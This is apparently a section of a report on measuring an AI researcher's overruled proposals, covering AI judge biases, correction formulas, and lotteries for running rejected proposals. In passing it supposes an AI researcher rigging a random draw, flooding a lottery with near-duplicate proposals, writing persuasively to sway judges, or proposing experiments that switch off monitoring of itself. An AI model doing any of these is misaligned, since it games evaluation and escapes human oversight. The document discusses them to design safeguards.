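Suppose a share d of all research decisions are detours and the rest are strong moments. The AI's overall win rate is then

d × 64% + (1 − d) × 20%.

| Share of moments that are detours | AI's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24.4% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |
| 100% | 64% |

If one in ten of people's decisions were detours, the AI would have the better idea about a quarter of the time. It would match them only if about 68% of their decisions were detours. These figures are illustrative, because the 64% is for Mythos Preview, while Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general, and because many real decisions are neither detours nor especially strong.

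A company can make the same selection by accident if it reviews overruled proposals only when the overseers' substitute has failed. Its assessment of the AI researcher will then leave out every overruled proposal whose substitute worked.

### Forecasting which idea will win

Researchers can check a forecaster's accuracy when somebody has run both options it compares. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods of getting past a chatbot's safety training. The forecaster reads a description of each idea, without the results, and predicts which one did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at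 least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

The trained system picked the winner 77% of the time. Models without this training, including GPT-4.1 itself, did about as well as guessing, even with the same search tool.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, to forecast 45 of the pairs. The panels' majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate specialist on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises the human score to 60%. The sample is small, and the specialists spent an average of only nine minutes on each pair. But if a company's overseers also chose no better than chance, the AI's score on its approved proposals would be close to its score on all of them.

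That conclusion may not carry over to rejected proposals. Both ideas in each pair were good enough for somebody to run and publish, while overseers also see plainly bad ideas, which are easier to recognise. A forecaster might also do well on published pairs by always choosing the newer method, since authors seldom publish a method that loses. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found the system about as accurate when the older idea had won, though it slightly preferred longer descriptions.

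The system also predicted whether each of 33 unpublished ideas, which researchers had carried out for another study, would beat an existing method. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Coin flips would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to predict which idea scored higher on a particular benchmark. It got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had no special training. The trained model was right on 71% of pairs with close results and about 85% of pairs with wider gaps. The paper compares it only with other models, so there is no human score.

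In these figures, a model gets credit for a pair only if it picks the winner twice, with the ideas presented in opposite orders. A model that guessed anew each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once and stuck to its answer would score 50%. On 705 pairs from fields other than language processing, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the trained model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. That result is hard to interpret because it falls between the two guessing scores. A company can't assume that a forecaster with a good score on familiar topics will do as well on unusual proposals, which are often the ones overseers reject.

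A forecaster's stated reasons may not help overseers check its predictions either. Mule and colleagues trained other versions of the model to explain their predictions. One version was still 71% accurate, but its explanations shrank to superficial remarks, such as claiming that an idea was more recent when the description contained no dates.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions closer to the work of an AI researcher in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They ran 2,653 experiments on nine setups for training or running language models, using about 172,000 hours of chip time. They gave Claude Opus 5 a description of a setup and a proposed change, and asked how much the change would improve the result. They then measured how well the predicted ranking of the changes correlated with the actual ranking.

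Without past results, the average correlation across five setups was 0.506. When the model was given the results of earlier experiments on the same setup, the average correlation rose to 0.774. If the improvements followed a normal distribution, these correlations would mean the model ordered about 68% and 79% of pairs correctly. Past results from other setups helped less, raising the average from 0.628 to 0.729 in a separate test on five setups.

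Past results mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models on one setup, and the weakest model with past results ranked changes better than the strongest without them. When the model had to choose 3 experiments out of 16, giving it past results from the same setup reduced the average loss from missing the best experiment by 58%.

A language model can correctly predict a result that a simple comparison with similar past projects gets wrong. In one case, several setups had improved when the researchers switched to variants of Muon, a procedure for updating a model's weights, so a statistical method that looked for similar past changes predicted a gain on another setup. But that setup already used Muon, and the proposed variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse, without seeing any past results.

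Wang and colleagues compared the language models with statistical methods, not with people. Their records include changes that made results worse, and no overseers had screened out changes that seemed unpromising on a hunch. A forecaster that learns only from a company's approved projects may overestimate the value of rejected proposals, as the statistical corrections did.

### When the answer is what researchers prefer

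When no benchmark can settle which research idea was better, a company might ask whether an AI model can recognise the proposals that experienced researchers would choose. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests this with proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four people scoring each one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

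At first, the researchers' preferences between two proposals agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. They disagreed most often because they expected an experiment to turn out differently (23%) or valued different things in a proposal (21%). In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal.

The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched that preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered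 the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

Nobody ran the proposals, so Baig and colleagues measured how well models predict preferences, and their results cannot show which proposals would have worked. The experts' 77% is a rate of agreement, and people can agree without being right. In the study by Wen and colleagues, each specialist sided with the panel's majority 75% of the time, but the majority was right only about half the time. (Even five people tossing coins would side with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it.)

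A model with a perfect score on TASTE would make the same choices as these researchers. If a company's overseers have similar preferences, the model will also reject the proposals they rejected, and the AI researcher's dissent accuracy will appear close to zero even if many of those proposals were good.

### How a judge's mistakes change the result

A judge that is usually right can still give a badly wrong estimate of dissent accuracy. Let w be the true dissent accuracy and a the judge's accuracy, meaning the chance that it rules correctly on a given disagreement. The judge sides with the AI researcher in two situations: when the AI was right and the judge recognises it, and when the AI was wrong and the judge makes a mistake. The measured dissent accuracy is therefore

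m = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w).

Suppose the AI researcher was right about 30 of 100 overruled proposals, and the judge's accuracy is 64%, about what Wen and colleagues' system achieved on the specialists' pairs. The judge correctly marks 0.64 × 30 = 19.2 of the 30 as good, and wrongly marks 0.36 × 70 = 25.2 of the other 70 as good. The measured rate is therefore 44.4% instead of 30%, and more than half of the proposals marked as good are the judge's mistakes.

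The error is m − w = (1 − a) × (1 − 2w), so the judge's mistakes pull the measured rate towards 50%. They make an AI researcher look better than it is if it is right in less than half of its disagreements, and worse if it is right in more than half. Where many projects fail regardless of who chooses them, dissent accuracy will usually be below 50%, so an imperfect judge will overstate it.

The same thing happens when a judge has to say whether each proposal would have succeeded. In the 200-proposal example, a judge with 64% accuracy would predict success for 12.8 of the 20 rejected proposals that would have worked and 28.8 of the 80 that would have failed, or about 42 in all. The company would then estimate the unfiltered success rate at 46%, when the true rate is 35%.

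If the company knows the judge's accuracy, it can work backwards:

w = (m + a − 1) / (2a − 1).

With a measured rate of m = 0.444 and a judge accuracy of a = 0.64, the corrected rate is 0.084 / 0.28 = 0.30. But dividing by 0.28 multiplies chance errors by about 3.6. With 100 disagreements, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the measured rate and about 18 for the corrected rate. A small mistake about the judge's accuracy also matters, because the corrected rate would be 22% if the company believed that a was 0.60 and 36% if it believed 0.70.

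### When the judge makes one kind of mistake more often

The correction also rests on the assumption that errors are symmetric, so that the judge is as likely to miss a good proposal as to credit a bad one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the general case. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good proposals that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of the others that it correctly turns down. The correction becomes

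w = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. The estimator reduces to the symmetric formula when both rates equal a.

The difference can be large. All three judges below rule correctly on 64% of disagreements, and the true dissent accuracy is 30% each time.

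| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate | After the symmetric correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the overseers | 36% | 76% | 27.6% | −30% |
| Errs equally both ways | 64% | 64% | 44.4% | 30% |
| Leans towards the AI | 92% | 52% | 61.2% | 90% |

A negative result at least warns the company that its assumption is wrong. The 90% looks like a real finding.

Real judges do make more errors in one direction than the other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a much weaker judge of AI agents that handle transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no failures. The correction cannot recover the true rate from that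 zero without separate human checks. A company would have the same problem if its judge never sided with the AI researcher.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, the company needs proposals with known results, and those are nearly always approved ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that error rates measured on one AI model's output apply to another's only if the judge errs in the same way on both. Applying error rates from approved proposals to rejected ones requires a similar assumption. A judge might easily recognise success among the familiar ideas that overseers tend to approve, but miss it among the strange ones they reject. The company cannot check this until someone runs some rejected proposals.

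The formula limits how large symmetric errors could have been in the next-step test. A judge with symmetric errors and accuracy a would credit the AI at a rate of at least 1 − a, even if the AI was never right. The Claude judge credited the models with about 20% of the strong moments, so if its errors were symmetric, its accuracy there was at least about 80%. If its accuracy was exactly 80% on both detours and strong moments, the corrected win rates would be 73% and zero, respectively.

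### Judges that favour their own model family

Anthropic's judge was a Claude model comparing Claude's suggestions with a person's, and AI judges tend to favour answers from their own family of models. Measuring this favouritism requires separating it from quality, since a judge from the strongest family will often be right to prefer that family's answers. To do this, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, kept the answer's model family fixed and changed the judge. Across 9,312 judgements and four families of openly available models, each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges.

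Hiding the author's name does little to prevent this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, each judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. An AI judge may favour an AI researcher from the same family partly because its writing style is familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the wording of same-family answers more easily, and that adjusting for this reduced the measured favouritism by 61%.

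The size and direction of the bias vary between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. One small Llama model underrated its own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on one set of questions. A company therefore cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount from every judge's scores, and would do better to compare verdicts from judges in several families.

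These studies compare answers written by AI models, so they do not show how much a Claude judge favours Claude over a person. If that bias added 7 points, an impartial judge would have given Mythos Preview 57% instead of 64%. The models scored low on the strong moments, so the judge did not always side with Claude, but it could still have been biased by several points.

### Persuasive write-ups

The AI researcher usually writes a full argument for its proposal, but the overseers' reasons for rejecting it may be one line in the log, or missing. A judge will then have much more material on the AI's side. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges prefer longer answers, even when they are less accurate, and that made-up references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges.

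*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) found that varying the language while keeping the information fixed changed simulated decisions. The effect was clear with text from smaller language models but not significant with text from larger ones. The result for larger models is somewhat reassuring, but an AI researcher whose training rewards approval has a stronger incentive to write persuasively than a model that only passes on information.

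Labels can also affect a judge's verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), telling GPT-4o that an expert had written an answer shifted its verdicts by up to 18%, and judges rarely mentioned such labels in their explanations. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that judges who saw an earlier evaluation moved their own scores towards it. Warning them did not help in the case tested. A judge that knows the overseers rejected a proposal will therefore probably rate it lower, which would make the AI researcher's dissents look worse than they were.

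The company can remove some of these differences before it asks for a verdict. Someone who does not know which side won can rewrite both plans at the same length and in the same format, leaving out who proposed them and what the overseers decided. The judge should also see each pair in both orders, because in the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55% of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. These steps will not correct a false claim in the proposal, such as an invented result from an earlier experiment.

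### Hindsight

People judge a decision more harshly when it turned out badly, even if nobody could have known that it would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) replicated a classic experiment on this effect. Participants read about a doctor who had decided to perform a risky heart operation and rated the decision from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when the patient died.

AI models can also learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) had models write notes for their own later use after a run in which the better of two tools had failed by chance. It reports that models with such a note chose the worse tool in 11.6% of their next runs, compared with 0.4% for models with an irrelevant note.

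Telling a judge to ignore the outcome seems to help in simple cases. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models how likely various everyday events were, before and after telling them what had happened. When Jhang told the models to set the outcome aside, none of the four configurations tested raised its estimates. Without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates rose by 3.9 percentage points. Judging a long research session is much harder, and the judge may struggle to separate what the researcher could have known from what came out later.

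The judge in Anthropic's test knew how each session ended. This helped it see that the human's step had failed, but gave it much less information about how the AI's step would have gone. A judge that simply marked the human down after a detour and up after a strong step would also favour the AI in the first set of moments and the human in the second, so the check on strong moments cannot separate good judgement from hindsight. Anthropic could test for hindsight by giving another judge only the work from before the human's step and comparing the two sets of verdicts.

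A company can avoid much of the problem by asking the judge only whether a rejected proposal would have succeeded, and only when its substitute failed. If the substitute succeeded, the rejected proposal could not have done better on a pass-or-fail scale, so no judgment is needed. The company can ask about the remaining proposals without telling the judge anything about their substitutes.

Suppose that 40 of 100 substitutes succeeded and 60 failed, and that 12 of the 60 proposals that the failed substitutes replaced would have worked. True dissent accuracy is then 12%. A judge with 64% accuracy and symmetric errors would estimate it at 39% if it ruled on all 100 disagreements. If it ruled only on the 60 where the substitute failed, it would correctly credit 7.7 of the 12 good proposals and wrongly credit 17.3 of the other 48. That is 25 of the 100 disagreements, for a measured dissent accuracy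 of 25%.

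## Approving some rejected proposals at random

A judge can only predict how a rejected proposal would have turned out. To get actual results, a company has to run some of the proposals its overseers rejected. If it picks them by lottery, they will differ from the other proposals in the draw only by chance. This is true even when overseers had private reasons for rejecting proposals, because the lottery is as likely to pick one that gave an overseer a bad feeling as any other.

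### How to run the lottery

A company could organise the lottery like this:

1. Overseers approve or reject each proposal as usual. They record their verdict, their reasons and the result that would count as a success.
2. They mark any rejected proposal that is too dangerous to run and keep it out of the draw.
3. Somebody who took no part in the review draws a fixed share of the other rejected proposals.
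4. The company gives each drawn proposal the budget it asked for and the same support as an approved one.
5. People who do not know which projects came from the lottery score the results.

Before the draw, overseers have to decide which rejected proposals are too dangerous to try. Otherwise an overseer who disliked a winning proposal could exclude it by declaring it too dangerous after the draw.

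The AI researcher must not be able to influence the draw. An AI with access to the company's computers might predict or change the output of a random number program, so a physical draw is safer. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws paper lots to break ties between grant applications. According to its *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, each application's number goes into an opaque capsule, somebody takes the capsules one by one from a clear bowl, and the foundation films the process.

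An AI researcher could also improve its chances by submitting several versions of the same idea. If every rejected proposal has a one-in-five chance of being approved at random, an idea submitted in ten versions has about an 89% chance of winning at least once. Overseers should therefore group near-identical proposals and enter them as one. The company should also avoid telling the AI which of its projects came from the lottery, because the AI might put more effort into those.

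### Weighting the results

In the 200-proposal example, suppose the company picks 20 of the 100 rejected proposals at random and runs them. Since 20 of the 100 would succeed if run, about 4 of the 20 it picks should succeed.

The company might simply add these results to its record, which gives 54 successes in 120 projects, or 45%. That is too high, because rejected proposals make up half of all the proposals but only a sixth of the results. Each drawn proposal had a one-in-five chance, so it should count five times:

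(50 + 4 × 5) / 200 = 35%.

This is inverse probability weighting again, but the company no longer has to estimate the probability from its records or assume that overseers had no unrecorded information, because it set the probability itself.

Simple pooling can also make the AI researcher look worse than it is. If 60 of the 100 rejected proposals would have succeeded, about 12 of the 20 drawn at random would succeed. Pooling would then give 62 out of 120, or 52%, when the true rate is 55%.

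With only 20 draws, luck matters. One extra success raises the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. The number of successes would be between 2 and 6 nearly nine times in ten, which puts the estimate between 30% and 40%. A larger lottery is more precise:

| Rejected proposals drawn | Weight of each result | Effect of one extra success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 points | 6 points |
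| 20 | 5 | 2.5 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 2 | 1 point | 2 points |

A company that can make only 20 draws a year could combine four years of results and get a standard error of about 2 points, as long as neither the AI researcher nor the overseers had changed much in that time.

The weights also multiply errors caused by how the company treats the drawn projects. Engineers may give little help to a project that their managers rejected. If one of the 4 projects that would have succeeded fails for lack of support, the estimate falls to 32.5%, which is too low. Harsh grading has the same effect. A team eager to prove the overseers wrong could instead raise the estimate too far.

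Analysts sometimes trim large weights, meaning that they cap them so that a few results cannot dominate. Suppose the company caps the weight at 3 instead of 5. The 20 drawn proposals then stand for 60 rejected ones instead of 100, and the estimate becomes

(50 + 4 × 3) / (100 + 60) = 38.75%.

The estimate's standard error falls from 4 points to 3, but the estimate is now biased towards the pooled figure of 45%, which a cap of 1 would give. Trimming makes more sense when a few proposals had a tiny chance of winning and so have weights of 50 or 100. A company that designs its own lottery can avoid such weights by giving every proposal in the draw at least a 10% chance.

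### A lottery for rejected loan applicants

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a lottery of this kind that a South African lender held in 2004 while reviewing about 3,000 new applicants. The lender's senior managers suspected that branch staff were turning away too many people. Loan officers approved 1,405 applications in the ordinary way. They classed 705 others as "egregious", for reasons such as suspected fraud or a very bad credit history, and the lender kept these out of the draw. The remaining 787 were marginal.

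Software then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve. Applicants with better credit scores had a 50% chance of being selected, and those with worse scores had a 25% chance. To estimate repayment for the whole marginal group, an analyst would therefore count each result from the better-scoring group twice and each one from the other group four times.

The lender told its officers to follow the software, but they made only 172 (53%) of the loans it picked at random. The lender had left in place their financial incentive to avoid risk. Of these borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those whom officers had approved normally. The marginal loans still seem to have been profitable, earning about $32 each by a conservative estimate, though less so than ordinary loans.

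The 71.5% covers only the lottery winners who passed a second screening by the officers, so it does not describe marginal applicants in general. About 123 of the 325 winners borrowed and repaid. The repayment rate for all winners would have been between 38%, if the 153 whom the officers refused had all defaulted, and 85%, if they had all repaid. An AI company that lets its overseers veto proposals chosen by the draw would have the same problem. It should make the draw binding and not hold a drawn project's failure against the overseer who rejected it.

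Some lenders approve a few applicants at random, without using their scores. Monedo approved 1,967 applicants this way, and Kozodoi and colleagues used the data to test reject inference. The share of good borrowers in this sample was 34%, which estimates the share among all applicants with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

Monedo drew from all its applicants, so its results need no weights. This method is wasteful for a company that can run few projects, because half of the draws in the 200-proposal example would go to proposals that overseers would have approved anyway. An estimate based only on 20 proposals drawn from all 200 would have a standard error of about 10 points. If the company instead drew the 20 from the rejected proposals and combined their results with those it already has, the standard error would be 4 points.

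### Interviewing people whom an algorithm preferred

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. An algorithm evaluated about 40,000 applications and selected roughly 800 applicants whose chance of a job offer it estimated to be at least 10%. Each of these applicants had an even chance of being randomly chosen for an automatic interview, so some got interviews even though people would have rejected them. Those who weren't chosen went through the company's usual screening by people.

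The interviewers did not know about the experiment. The company's database made it look as if a human screener had chosen every candidate, so nobody could mark down the algorithm's choices or give them special help.

The human screeners would have chosen many of the 800 themselves. About half of the algorithm's candidates got an interview without its help, and the lottery raised that share by about 30 percentage points. To find the pass rate of the extra people, Cowgill compared the two groups:

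pass rate of extra interviews = difference in the share who passed / difference in the share interviewed.

Of the candidates interviewed only because of the coin, 37% passed. If the coin had put 400 people in each group, it would have caused about 120 extra interviews, and about 44 of those people would have passed. Cowgill says that these candidates were about 14% more likely to pass than the ones whom both the screeners and the algorithm chose. The screeners had usually rejected the candidates interviewed because of the coin for lacking qualifications.

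This experiment comes closest to directly testing overruled recommendations, because it produced results for people whom the algorithm favoured and the screeners would have refused. It does not show how the other 39,000 or so applicants would have done, because the algorithm did not recommend them and they were not in the draw.

Cowgill's 37% corresponds to the success rate of overruled proposals, not to dissent accuracy. The company made an offer to everyone who passed, so an extra candidate did not take anyone's place, whereas an AI researcher's proposal usually competes with another project for the same chips.

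### Running both sides of a disagreement

To measure dissent accuracy, a company needs the results of both the overruled proposal and its substitute. If a lottery gives a winning proposal the chips meant for its substitute, the company gets only one of those results.

The 100 disagreements used earlier to test a judge show the difference. If 20 of the overruled proposals would have worked in all, the disagreements divide like this:

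| | Substitute succeeds | Substitute fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI's proposal would succeed | 8 | 12 |
| AI's proposal would fail | 32 | 48 |

Dissent accuracy is 12%. The overseers' choice was better in 32% of disagreements, and the other 56% were ties.

Suppose the company chose at random which of the two projects to run in each disagreement. It would learn that the AI's proposals succeed about 20% of the time and the substitutes about 40%. This would show that the overseers choose better on average. But dissent accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 20%, because the company would not know how often the substitute would also have succeeded when the AI's proposal did.

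In a paired run, the company carries out both projects with equal budgets and scores them against a bar it set beforehand. This adds one full project per disagreement. For the reordered training text, the second project would take another two weeks on a few hundred chips. Twenty pairs would add 20 projects to the year's work, and a company without spare chips would have to cancel something else. If it cancelled 20 of the overseers' substitutes in other disagreements, it would lose about 8 successes and gain about 4.

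When projects only pass or fail, a successful substitute settles the disagreement, so the company can save money by waiting for the substitute's result. It can then draw its 20 proposals from the 60 disagreements in which the substitute failed. About 4 would succeed, and since each represents three disagreements, the estimate is 12 out of 100, which is the correct 12%. The standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 if the company draws from all 100.

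Waiting has two drawbacks. First, the AI's proposal starts later, so it may benefit from better tools or from lessons learned when the substitute failed. Second, the company cannot estimate the unfiltered success rate from this draw alone, because it leaves out the 40 disagreements in which the substitute succeeded. If the company scores projects on a finer scale, it has to run both proposals in every disagreement it draws, because a successful substitute might still have done worse than the AI's proposal.

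### What happened when researchers carried out AI ideas

Few people have funded full runs of many AI proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for better ways to word instructions to language models (prompting). An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed 24 of the ideas, and human experts had proposed the other 19. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and then received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether the AI or a human had proposed it. The random assignment stopped researchers from picking only the ideas that looked best.

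The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the method itself. Another 58 experts then scored the papers and code without knowing who had proposed the ideas. Experts in an earlier study had scored the same ideas on paper, so Si and colleagues could compare the scores before and after:

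| Score out of 10 | Before the project | After the project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on both measures, and on novelty and excitement. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones at first and lower at the end, but the final difference could be due to chance when each idea counts as one observation.

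The comments suggest a reason for the drop. Experts who read only the idea often assumed that the method would work, and said the paper would be good if it did. Experts who saw the finished project could check the results, and they also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas had looked exciting because they included studies with native speakers or other human evaluators, but the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save money. This happened to 6 of the AI ideas, but leaving those out did not change the conclusions.

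A company that asks judges to read its rejected proposals could therefore overrate them, and overrate an AI researcher's more than a person's. The size of the effect may be different now, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, and it may differ between prompting ideas and ideas that require large training runs. Overseers had not rejected any of these ideas, so the study does not measure dissent accuracy.

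The study by Si and colleagues gives an idea of the cost. They paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an average project. Four or five reviews at $50 each bring that to nearly $2,900, before computing costs. A pair of such projects would cost about $5,700, and 20 pairs about $115,000. An AI researcher that carries out its own proposals would save most of the labour, but computing may cost far more than it did for the study's prompting experiments. The AI would also know which ideas were its own, so the company would lose one of the study's safeguards.

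### Lotteries in research funding

Several research funders already use lotteries, though mainly to reduce bias or save reviewers' time. The lotteries usually cover only applications that reviewers like or find hard to separate. Heyard and co-authors (2021) note that reviewers agree little, especially about proposals near the funding line, and introduce a statistical model that ranks proposals while allowing for uncertainty in their scores. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) used a lottery for a middle group of good but not excellent proposals in a fellowship scheme between 2018 and 2020.

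Since 2021 the SNSF has allowed lots to be drawn in all its schemes, but only to decide between tied proposals at the funding line. In the March 2021 round for mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, this affected 9 of 278 proposals. The SNSF reports that applicants generally accepted such decisions during the pilot phase. Their acceptance is not evidence of how the funded research turned out, and 9 projects would be too few to measure that reliably.

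The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, uses a much wider lottery for its small research grants. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, which about 60% pass, and a lottery then decides which of these get the money. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the trial began in 2022 and has been extended to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research from grants that last up to two years. The results should describe everything above the threshold, but there will be none for the roughly 40% of applications below it.

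The lottery has also changed who applies. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025, *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*) compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships that had no lottery, and found that the scheme attracted about 500 more applicants a year. An AI researcher might also propose different things if it knew that some rejected proposals would run anyway. The success rate the company measured might then differ from the AI's rate before the lottery.

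The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has results from both a jury and a lottery in "Experiment!", a programme that offered up to €120,000 per project for risky ideas. Knoke explains in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that from 2017 the foundation's staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications in each round. A jury removed the ones it considered unsuitable and chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put all the suitable applications, including the jury's picks, into a drum and drew as many as the jury had chosen.

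In the final evaluation, 60% of the projects chosen by the jury and 60% of those chosen by lottery had produced publications. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme, took this as evidence that the lottery had not lowered quality. One would expect equal rates if the jury had no skill at choosing between suitable applications.

The evidence is weaker than the matching figures suggest. If each group had 75 projects, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for the jury. A publication is also an easy standard to meet, and the jury may have been better at picking the few most important projects. Because the drum contained the jury's favourites, some of the lottery's winners may have been applications the jury would have ranked highly.

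None of the three funders learns how its clearly rejected applications would have done. More than 5,000 researchers applied to the Volkswagen programme over eight rounds. Even if every round had a shortlist of 120, fewer than 1,000 applications would have reached the jury.

Suppose an AI company copied these funders and held a lottery only for near misses. In the 200-proposal example, suppose 40 of the 100 rejected proposals are near misses, 12 of which would succeed, and 8 of the other 60 would also succeed. The company draws 20 near misses and 6 succeed, so it can fairly conclude that about 12 of the 40 would have worked. If it applies this 30% success rate to all 100 rejected proposals, it will estimate the unfiltered success rate at 40% instead of 35%. Without that assumption, it can say only that the unfiltered rate is between 31% and 61%, depending on how the other 60 would have turned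 out.

### Proposals too dangerous to run

Some proposals should not enter a lottery. An AI researcher might suggest an experiment that requires switching off the monitoring of its own actions, or one that could produce a working cyberweapon. What the company might learn about the AI's judgement from running such an experiment would not justify the risk.

If overseers bar 10 of the 100 rejected proposals, a lottery can provide results only for the other 90. Suppose all 20 potential successes are among those 90, and the lottery estimates their number correctly. The unfiltered rate is then 70 out of 200 (35%) if all the barred proposals would have failed, and 80 out of 200 (40%) if all of them would have succeeded. Drawing more of the 90 reduces the error due to chance, but the 5-point range would remain even if the company ran all 90, or held the same lottery every year and always barred the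 same share.

The 10 barred proposals make up a tenth of the disagreements, so dissent accuracy may be uncertain by up to 10 points. The substitutes narrow this range. If 4 of the 10 substitutes succeeded, 6 points of uncertainty remain.

A company could ask a judge or forecaster to guess the missing results, but it could not check the guesses. Their error rate on the drawn proposals might not apply to the ones that overseers barred because they were unusual.

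A dangerous experiment may succeed by its own standard and still do harm, so the success rate doesn't show how dangerous an AI researcher's proposals are. If 5% of the proposals are too dangerous to run, that is a strong reason to keep reviewing all of them, even if the researcher's unfiltered success rate is high. The company should therefore report the number of barred proposals beside the success rate.

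### Whether a lottery overrides the overseers

Overseers may object that a lottery takes the decision away from the people best able to make it and uses chips on proposals they rejected for reasons they believe in. Critics raised a similar objection at a Volkswagen Foundation conference in December 2022, saying that scientific quality must come first and that funding without expert decisions risked becoming arbitrary. Even most researchers who had won grants from the programme considered it crucial that a jury had reviewed their applications before the draw.

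One reply is that the overseers still choose what enters the lottery. They can bar anything dangerous, and they and the company can agree on how many proposals to draw and how much to spend. The AI researcher recommended every proposal in the draw, which is at least one argument for trying them. If the overseers were right to reject these proposals, most of the drawn projects will fail, and the company will have evidence for keeping the overseers in charge.

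Overseers who can bar proposals from the draw can use that power to protect their own record. An overseer who dislikes an idea could call it dangerous so that nobody tests it. In the example, each barred proposal adds half a percentage point to the range for the unfiltered rate. If overseers barred 60 of the 100, the range would be 30 points wide, no narrower than in the lottery for near misses. The company can discourage this misuse by allowing proposals to be barred only for safety or legal reasons, and by having someone other than the original overseer confirm each case.

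The objection is stronger when chips are scarce and the overseers have already shown good judgement. Repeating a 20-proposal lottery every year would then give up several successes each time to confirm what the company already knows. The company could draw fewer proposals after the early results, and return to a larger lottery when it gets a new AI researcher or new overseers. But before the first lottery, it has no results showing that the overseers judge well, and 20 draws are enough to detect a serious problem. If 60 of the 100 rejected proposals would have succeeded, about 12 of the 20 drawn would succeed instead of 4, and a difference that large would very rarely arise by chance.

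## Giving rejected proposals a small budget

A lottery that runs 20 rejected proposals in full takes chips that 20 other projects could have used. A company that can't spare that many chips can still give its rejected proposals a small budget. It can run a pilot of every rejected proposal, meaning a smaller version of the project, such as the same experiment on a much smaller model. Or it can give the AI researcher a fixed amount of chip time to use on rejected ideas as it likes.

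Pilots give the company a result for every rejected proposal, though a less reliable one than a full run would. An allowance produces results only for the ideas the AI picks.

### Correcting for a pilot's mistakes

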